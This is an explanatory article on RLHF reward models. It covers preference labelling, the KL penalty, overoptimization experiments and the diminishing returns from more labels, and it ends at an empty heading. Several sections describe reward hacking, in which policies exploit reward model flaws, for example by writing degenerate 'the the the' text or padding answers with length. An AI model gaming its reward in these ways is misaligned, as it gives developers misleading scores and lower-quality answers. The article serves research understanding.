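# Do language models need human-labelled reward models to keep improving?

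## What is a reward model, and what is said to limit it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. It became widely known in late 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT. RLHF relies on a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which is high if people would probably like the answer. Developers build the reward model from preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

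Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring every answer it tries, and a reward model provides those scores so that people don't have to read every answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest applications of this method to language models, used two million trial answers in each training run. People compared answers about 5,000 times for the simpler tasks and 60,000 times for summarising, and the reward model scored the rest.

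Some researchers think this arrangement limits how far a language model can improve without more human labelling. The reward model has learned only from answers that people compared. In their view, its scores become unreliable once the language model produces different, and perhaps better, answers, and stay unreliable until people label those too.

### How the training works

Developers start from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties.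 Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers.

To collect comparisons, the developer then has the model produce two or more answers to a prompt and asks a person which is best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. Such a label does not record why the person chose an answer, and the chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternatives. Developers accept these limits because, as Lambert explains in *Preference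 Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

To turn the comparisons into scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

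P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so choosing B leads to a larger adjustment.

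Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 73%. Liu and colleagues point out that only the difference between scores matters, so a single score means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy measurements of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the standard term for the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the policy finds answers that score well for bad reasons (overoptimization, which the next section takes up). Developers have therefore usually subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model.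 In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, training maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability of the answer under the policy, and ρ(y|x) its probability under the starting model. The number β sets how much the movement costs. If the policy has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. One was that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked the labellers to judge.

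Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective in *Lecture 10*. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, and β is 0.5, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the other, or 88% against 12% if there are no other answers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the procedure as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the scores as the evidence that revises it.

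*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model whose recipe ChatGPT followed. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data. It used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts with human rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. So the reward model did work on answers that nobody had ranked, at least when they were no further from the ranked answers than these. Ouyang and colleagues added that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, then training a new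 reward model and a new policy.

RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert describes the 2025 recipe for DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, in which most of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards. These are scores from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer. Reward models fitted to preferences are used at the end, for general requests. A limit on human-labelled reward models would therefore affect some parts of current training more than others. Lambert's lecture also reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two 2026 models, dropped the penalty.

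### Who says that human labels limit progress

The most systematic account of these limits is a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It separates tractable problems, which better practice could address, from fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF. One problem it classes as fundamental is "an inherent cost/quality tradeoff" in collecting feedback. For example, RLHF on a finite budget suffers whether or not long conversations are included, because including them makes each judgement slower or worse, while leaving them out means the reward model learns little about them. Another is that people judge difficult work badly, even with full information and plenty of time.

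Casper and colleagues class the policy's drift away from labelled answers as a tractable problem. A reward model that is trained once and never updated will typically be inaccurate off its training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The usual remedy, they write, is to collect fresh preference labels after some number of training rounds. Collecting too often wastes labels, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the scores mean little. The two classifications are in tension, because the remedy for this tractable problem requires more labels, and they call the cost of labels a fundamental problem. Much of the case for a labelling bottleneck depends on that connection.

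Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, and says that getting the most out of such data can take millions. He also says that labels become less useful as the model changes, because the most useful ones compare answers from the current model or a closely related one, so a company cannot buy a large stock once and rely on it.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, took a harsher view in an August 2024 post excerpted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He wrote that the reward model is "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to the kind of answer that human raters tend to like, which is a proxy for solving the problem. In the full post, *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Karpathy uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players by playing games and learning from who won. If its developers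 had used RLHF, they would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which looked better, fitted a reward model to perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and trained the program to reach positions with high scores.

Karpathy gave two reasons why this would have led nowhere interesting. First, a position that looks good to people may not lead to a win. Second, and much worse in his view, a reward model with billions of parameters gives some positions very high scores by accident, and training steers the policy towards them. In the same way, he wrote, a language model can learn to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" and get excellent scores. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data with the right labels, but others appear in the next run, so they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

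Karpathy still thought RLHF worth doing, largely because people find it easier to choose the best of several poems about paperclips than to write one. But he wanted a reward as hard to game as winning at Go, and said nobody had yet convincingly shown that a language model could be trained this way in an open domain at scale. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* summarised his view as treating RLHF as a bottleneck and a stopgap, though his post does not use the word "bottleneck". According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*, he later grew sceptical of reinforcement learning for language models more broadly and looked instead to environments in which a model acts and then receives the results.

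The boldest estimate of how many labels people would have to supply comes from a 2023 online forum discussion. It began with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that small errors multiply as an answer gets longer. One participant argued that the problem was the training text. Chess books contain competent analysis, so they give a model few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and recovering, and a model that wrongly states that a queen has been captured carries on as though it had. The participant proposed taking every physics book ever written, inserting passages by a language model, and having people write a correction after each mistake. No such collection existed, the participant argued, and people would need to label errors on the scale of the training set itself, which for these models meant the entire internet. Another participant replied that GPT-4 could already make the corrections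 without people.

### What the claim consists of

These positions are often treated as a single claim that human curation holds language models back. That claim has at least three parts, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

One part of the claim is that each further gain in quality needs more human labels. This would be false if a fixed stock of labels supported continued improvement, or if a modest number of well-chosen labels produced large gains. The forum participant thought that enough labels would solve the problem, while Karpathy doubted that any number would, since each repaired reward model has new faults that the policy can exploit. An experiment that showed steady gains from more labels would support the forum participant's view over Karpathy's.

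Another part of the claim is that errors compound from step to step in long chains of work, and that only people can correct them. These are separate assertions. Errors might compound badly in a long calculation, but people would not be needed if a program could catch every one. Or errors might compound very little because the model notices and repairs them along the way.

The remaining part of the claim is that, although language models can supply preference labels or scores in place of people (AI feedback), reward models built this way do not remove the need for human-labelled ones. The obvious test is to train one policy on human labels and another on AI feedback, then compare the results using human judges or some independent check. Even a tie would not settle the question, because the model that supplied the feedback had probably learned from human labels itself. AI feedback might then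 have reduced the human contribution or only moved it to an earlier stage.

### Three meanings of "beyond the training distribution"

The same arguments lean on the idea of answers that lie beyond the training distribution, and the phrase can mean quite different things.

One possible limit is distribution shift, where a reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019. Their reward model could start out fitted to the starting model's answers, but the policy could move far from that model during training, so they kept collecting labels as it changed. In one of their summarising tasks, people preferred the policy trained this way to one trained on a single early batch of labels 71% of the time. In the style tasks, the extra labels made no clear difference. Collecting fresh comparisons is a natural response to this kind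 of shift, though perhaps not the only one.

It can also mean answers that the pretrained model would hardly ever write. The starting model and the penalty set this limit, and labels have little effect on it. Under the exact solution above, an answer with zero starting probability keeps zero probability whatever its score. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, so in theory a high enough score could make almost any answer likely. But in practice training can score only the answers that the policy produces, so even a perfect reward model would not help if the right answer turns up once in a trillion attempts.

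A reward model can also be limited because labellers cannot judge some answers. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. A reward model trained on such judgements learns the same mistakes, and more labels from the same people would make it reproduce them more faithfully. Better-informed labellers or tools for checking answers might help.

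Whether the pretrained model can write a good answer, whether the comparison data contains similar answers, and whether labellers can judge the answer are separate questions. A limerick about tax law may resemble nothing in the comparison data, yet almost any labeller can say whether it works. With a long mathematical proof, the pretrained model can sometimes write a correct one and the reward model may have been trained on many comparisons of proofs, but the labellers who made those comparisons may have been guessing.

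## What happens when a model is trained beyond the answers people compared?

A reward model might score 10,000 possible answers to a prompt and rank almost all of them sensibly, but give very high scores to five bad ones. Picking an answer at random would almost never turn up one of those five, but picking the highest-scoring answer probably would. Training a policy is much closer to picking the highest-scoring answer, because it makes high-scoring answers more probable whether or not they deserve their scores.

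Training itself causes distribution shift. Even if the prompts stay the same, the policy's answers drift away from the ones people compared and towards the ones the reward model overrates. Developers can easily miss this because they usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that high accuracy on that test guarantees little once the policy produces answers that were rare or absent in that data.

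In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning reward, but the reward no longer matches what people want.

### The experiment that measured the effect

Researchers need to measure a policy's true quality at many points to find out when it starts to get worse, and paying people to judge that many answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these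 comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

They compared reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, with best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the starting model unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting model follows from n alone:

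KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Under both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

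R is the gold reward, set to zero for the starting model's average answer and measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The number a sets how fast the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

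These curves are averages, and single questions behave much more erratically. One example is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell below zero. From 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge, so even the gold model was evidently unreliable on riddles.

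### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). Putting that value back into the formula gives a maximum gold reward of a²/(4b).

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats. Best-of-n reaches this peak at an n of about 1,400. Drawing 60,000 answers instead would lower the gold reward only to about 1.16, so in this example drawing too many answers wastes a lot of computation but lowers quality only slightly.

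For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward peaks there, at b·exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, again for illustration, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. Reducing b to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises the reward to 3.1. If the formula holds that far, a fairly small improvement in the reward model allows much more useful training.

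Gao and colleagues obtained improvements of this kind by making the reward model larger. They trained proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. The larger ones reached higher gold rewards, and b fell smoothly as size increased. This is evidence that further gains in quality don't always need more labels, at least while the reward model is small enough to benefit from growing.

Making the policy larger did not help in the same way. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

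"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. A developer therefore cannot apply one method's safe KL limit to the other.

### Why the gold reward falls as well as levelling off

Some of the gap between proxy and gold reward is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error, the gold score and the error are both normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the gold score. An answer that the proxy puts 3 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points above average in gold score, because the other point comes from the error. This noise is harmless, since a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average.

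Noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then learns to write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT.

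On this reading, a reflects how much of the proxy's gain comes from noise, and b mostly reflects distribution shift. Gao and colleagues did not test this reading directly, but it affects which remedy would work. They calculated that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh labels would reduce the loss due to b but not the loss due to noise.

### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a synthetic gold model might not behave like people, for instance because reward models tend to make similar mistakes. Their experiment also left out any errors that human labellers make.

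In an earlier test that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues (2022) split real preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This confirms that a policy can learn the quirks of a particular reward model. The test probably understates the problem, since both reward models would share any mistake that labellers made consistently.

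More recent work has found the same pattern with newer models and other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examined training with rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

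*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines even in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and related the height of the peak to the number of comparisons, a result discussed in the next section.

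### Can reweighting produce anything new?

The previous section showed that, with a KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by score. People sometimes take this result to mean that RLHF can only rearrange what the pretrained model already knows. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains where the result comes from and what the penalty contributes.

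Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Such a policy would write the same poem every time it was asked for one about the sea.

With the penalty, training has a different target. Write π₀ for the starting model and π* for the reweighted one, so that π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Solving the definition of π* for r and substituting the result into the training objective gives

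average reward − β·KL(π, π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*)

β·log Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when KL(π, π*) is zero. This happens only when the policy equals the reweighted model.

This limits what training can produce, but less than "only rearranges" suggests. Suppose a brilliant answer has a starting probability of one in a million, nearly all other answers score 1.5 points lower, and β is 0.1. Reweighting makes the brilliant answer about 3.3 million times as likely relative to the others, and the best policy gives it about 77% of the time. A user would reasonably say the model had learned to do something new. The answer doesn't have to resemble any that people compared, as long as the reward model scores it correctly.

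A terrible answer that the reward model overrates by the same 1.5 points gets the same boost. The formula uses only the scores, so it amplifies rare mistakes as much as rare successes. When the reward model makes such a mistake, reweighting produces Karpathy's example of a model that answers "The the the" and earns an excellent score.

The formula also describes only the end point of training, which the policy may never reach because it learns only from answers it produces. It might still get there in stages if somewhat better answers also score well and each step makes still better ones more likely.

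Aouad and colleagues put a limit on how much a model can improve by moving a given distance (KL divergence) from its starting point, however good the reward model is. If gold scores are normally distributed and the starting model chooses answers without regard to them, a policy K nats away can improve by at most √(2K) standard deviations on average, or about 3.5 at 6.25 nats. A better starting model can therefore raise scores beyond what a better reward model could achieve at the same distance.

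### How well do reward models handle unfamiliar cases?

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training pushes answers towards a reward model's mistakes. Two 2026 studies tested reward models on preferences or answers that their training data might not represent well, but did not train a policy against the reward models.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models account for differences in what users want. They had language models write four answers to each question, varying in style, including formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote prompts for which only one of the four was suitable. For a question about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets.

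The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable answer from four options 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was a large language model prompted to rank all four answers, and it gave the same ranking for three wordings of the same request in only 16% of cases. The best conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, picked the suitable answer 49.16% of the time and kept its ranking in 58% of cases. On simple pairs, the conventional model chose correctly about 70% of the time. Choosing the best of four is harder because overrating just one alternative can lead to the wrong choice. The same problem arises when optimising against a reward model, but with far more than four candidates.

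These results show that reward models respond poorly to stated preferences about style. They are weaker evidence of whether reward models can recognise good work. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code in the answers were correct, so a reward model's wrong choices on those answers were errors about style. Language models wrote the prompts and the answers, so scores on real users' requests might differ.

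Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identified two factors that affect how well comparisons prepare a reward model for the answers it will later score. The first is the margin, the difference in true score between two answers. A larger margin helps because a small scoring error is less likely to reverse the ranking. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the labelled comparisons determine the scores of those later answers.

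Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by the two candidate reward models whose disagreement on the labelled pairs is smallest relative to their disagreement on new answers. If two candidates agree on every labelled pair but disagree about new answers, connectivity is zero. The labels cannot show which candidate is right, and collecting more labels on similar pairs would not help. If candidates that disagree about new answers always disagree about the labelled pairs too, the labels can separate them. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy that improves as margin and connectivity increase.

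They also tested the idea on four real preference datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each and tested all four models on the same questions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
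| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety comparisons, which cover general requests less well. Reward models trained on them did about 8 percentage points worse than the one trained on UltraFeedback. SHP came second, with the highest connectivity but smaller margins. With the number of labels fixed, the choice of what to compare made a considerable difference.

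The table also shows that even the reward models trained mostly on safety comparisons were right about three times in four on general requests. This is evidence against the idea that scores become meaningless as soon as answers fall outside the labelled set. But another reward model supplied the test labels, and nobody had optimised the test answers to exploit the models being tested. A reward model can be right about three-quarters of ordinary pairs and still badly overrate the few answers that training would lead a language model to produce.

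### What remedies have researchers tried?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the gold reward falls. The proxy reward keeps rising even after that point, so developers need an independent measure to tell when to stop. They can use human judgements or a second reward model, like the one Bai and colleagues trained on half of their labels.

The KL penalty is meant to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point, which a developer could also have done by stopping early. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had some evidence that their result depended on the training settings, so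 they and Lambert may both be right about different set-ups.

Another approach is to train an ensemble of several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 5.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Both answers average 2, but one model probably scored the second too high by mistake. Using the lowest score instead of the average gives the first answer 1.9 and the second 0.5.

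This is a form of pessimistic scoring, which marks an answer down when the reward model has little evidence about it. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that training on the best-fitting scores can fail where training on pessimistic ones succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers. However, pessimistic scoring marks down unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, so it makes training safer without adding any information to the reward model about new kinds of answer.

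Ensembles also fail when every member makes the same mistake, which may happen when they all learned from the same labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that ensembles make reward models more robust to distribution shift but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. The same holds for averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models may not be a good guide to how unfamiliar an answer is. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with DPO under weaker and stronger constraints to stay near the starting model. The more tightly constrained policies wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data, which the paper says is contrary to the conventional expectation. But the reward models disagreed more about those answers. The paper suggests that the answers had become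 too alike and clustered in a region where the reward models happened to disagree.

Developers can also correct mistakes as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for bad habits during training and adds penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the method allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. Without the penalties, habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most answers, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

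In the same paper, retraining the reward model on the bad habits already found did not stop the policy from exploiting it. The reward model's test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The penalties worked better, but the method can add one only after a habit has appeared, and the paper tested the method on one task at a time.

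## How much do more human labels buy?

A reward model trained on more preference labels makes fewer mistakes, and a developer can train the policy against it for longer before overoptimization begins. But each extra label helps less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, the largest possible improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

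### The most that a set of labels can buy

In their setting, every possible answer has a gold score, and these scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A labeller compares M pairs of answers, which the developer picked without knowing any of the scores. The policy uses the results to choose a relevant answer, but it has to stay within K nats of a starting model that ignores the scores. On average, the policy can beat the starting model by at most

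s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Only the smaller of the two terms matters. If K is the smaller, extra labels are wasted, and if the label term is the smaller, extra training is wasted and may do harm. With p at 0.01, the formula gives these limits:

| Labels (M) | Largest possible gain | KL divergence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 s | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 3.3 s | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.9 s | 7.6 nats |
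| 1 million | 4.5 s | 9.9 nats |
| 10 million | 4.9 s | 12.2 nats |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the cap from 3.9 s to 4.9 s. Doubling the cap from 3.9 s would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ labels, or roughly 100,000 from every person alive. Nobody knows the right value of p for a real collection of prompts. But a p ten times larger has the same effect as ten times as many labels, so it would only move each row of the table down by one.

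The last column also suggests how hard to train. With 100,000 labels, a developer using best-of-n would reach 7.6 nats by drawing about 5,400 answers per prompt, and drawing more could not raise the cap.

### Why the cap rises so slowly

The proof has two halves, one for each term, and the first concerns K. The starting model's answers don't depend on the scores, so their scores follow the original bell curve. The policy has to shift that curve upwards, and raising the average by g standard deviations requires K to be at least g²/2 nats. A gain of 3 s therefore requires at least 4.5 nats, and a gain of 4 s at least 8. This is the √(2K) limit from the previous section.

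M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any others, so the policy can expect only an average score from those. About 2pM of the labelled answers are relevant to a given prompt, and at best the labels would reveal which of these has the highest score.

The best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows, because very high scores are rare. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. This slow growth is why the formula has a logarithm.

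Aouad and colleagues let the policy use the labels directly, so the cap holds however a developer fits the reward model. It also holds when labellers are perfectly accurate, so better labelling can bring a policy closer to the cap but cannot raise it.

They also described a way to achieve this kind of growth. The developer takes about √(2M) answers, the labeller compares every pair, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. With enormous numbers of labels, this comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the cap, but it does much worse with ordinary numbers. With 100,000 comparisons, the labeller can rank 447 answers, and if p is 0.01, only four or five of them suit a given prompt. The best of those would be about 1 s above average, far below the cap of 3.9 s. Another choice of pairs might do better.

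### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on language models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. They took 1,000 user prompts from Arena, a website for comparing models, and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each. The gold model compared these answers in 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

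For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log M explained 99.0%. Log M even fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) when random noise reversed about a third of the gold model's labels. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

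The two formulas diverge outside the range of the experiment. Under both, increasing the labels a thousandfold, from 300,000 to 300 million, would produce roughly as much gain as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did. The extra gain would be about 85% of the earlier gain under the √(log M) formula and about 111% under the log M formula.

Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore measured the value of labelling more prompts. Comparing more answers to the same prompts might be worth less.

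The experiment also leaves out several things developers do. A model supplied the labels, the pairs were fixed in advance, and no policy was trained with reinforcement learning. In place of reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 answers as ideal training would, and found the same pattern. They leave human preferences, policy training and choosing pairs as labelling proceeds to later work.

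### What labels reveal about other answers

With real preferences, comparing two answers can reveal something about a third. If people keep choosing explanations that include an example, a reward model can learn to give high scores to other explanations with examples, even ones nobody has compared. The theory rules this out by treating the scores of different answers as independent.

The proxies in the experiment must also have generalised from labelled answers to unlabelled ones. The 128 test prompts were new, and nobody had labelled any of the answers to them. The proxies still chose better than chance, and improved with more labels, which would have been impossible if labels revealed nothing about other answers. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well labels carry over between prompts, but the theory does not explain how they carry over. The results therefore support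 the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it, and a reward model that generalised better might depart from the curve.

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, exploited the similarity between answers. They started with 1,000 preference pairs and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent text. They then made small random changes to compressed versions of these embeddings and gave each altered answer the same label as the original. Reward models trained on the enlarged dataset did better than reward models whose extra pairs were written and labelled by a language model. Tao and colleagues also proved that the altered pairs keep roughly the same preference order when the changes are small. The method gets more training data from each label, but the altered answers stay close to ones that people had already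 judged.

### More prompts without more labels

An influential pessimistic result about scaling up RLHF concerned prompts more than labels. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (December 2024), Hou, Du and colleagues reported that extra effort improves models much less in RLHF than in pretraining. They trained more than 20 models with up to 200 billion parameters. In one experiment, they kept the reward model fixed and trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

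Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

The 200,000 prompts came with no new labels, so the experiment showed the limits of training against an unchanged reward model. The reward model continued to improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with between 5 and 40 solutions each, and tested whether the reward model could pick correct solutions to other questions. For a dataset of a given size, more questions helped more than more solutions per question. But these labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment does not show that preference labels, which are a matter of opinion, would bring the same steady improvement.

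Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance later found a similar plateau with far more prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they added five million prompts to an original one million, and the policy did no better. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be very good. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained wording patterns that the reward model overrated.

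They got better results by keeping only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy scored lowest, and by starting training with coding and mathematics, where automatic checks made the reward harder to exploit. Neither change required more preference labels.

### Which labels, and how many

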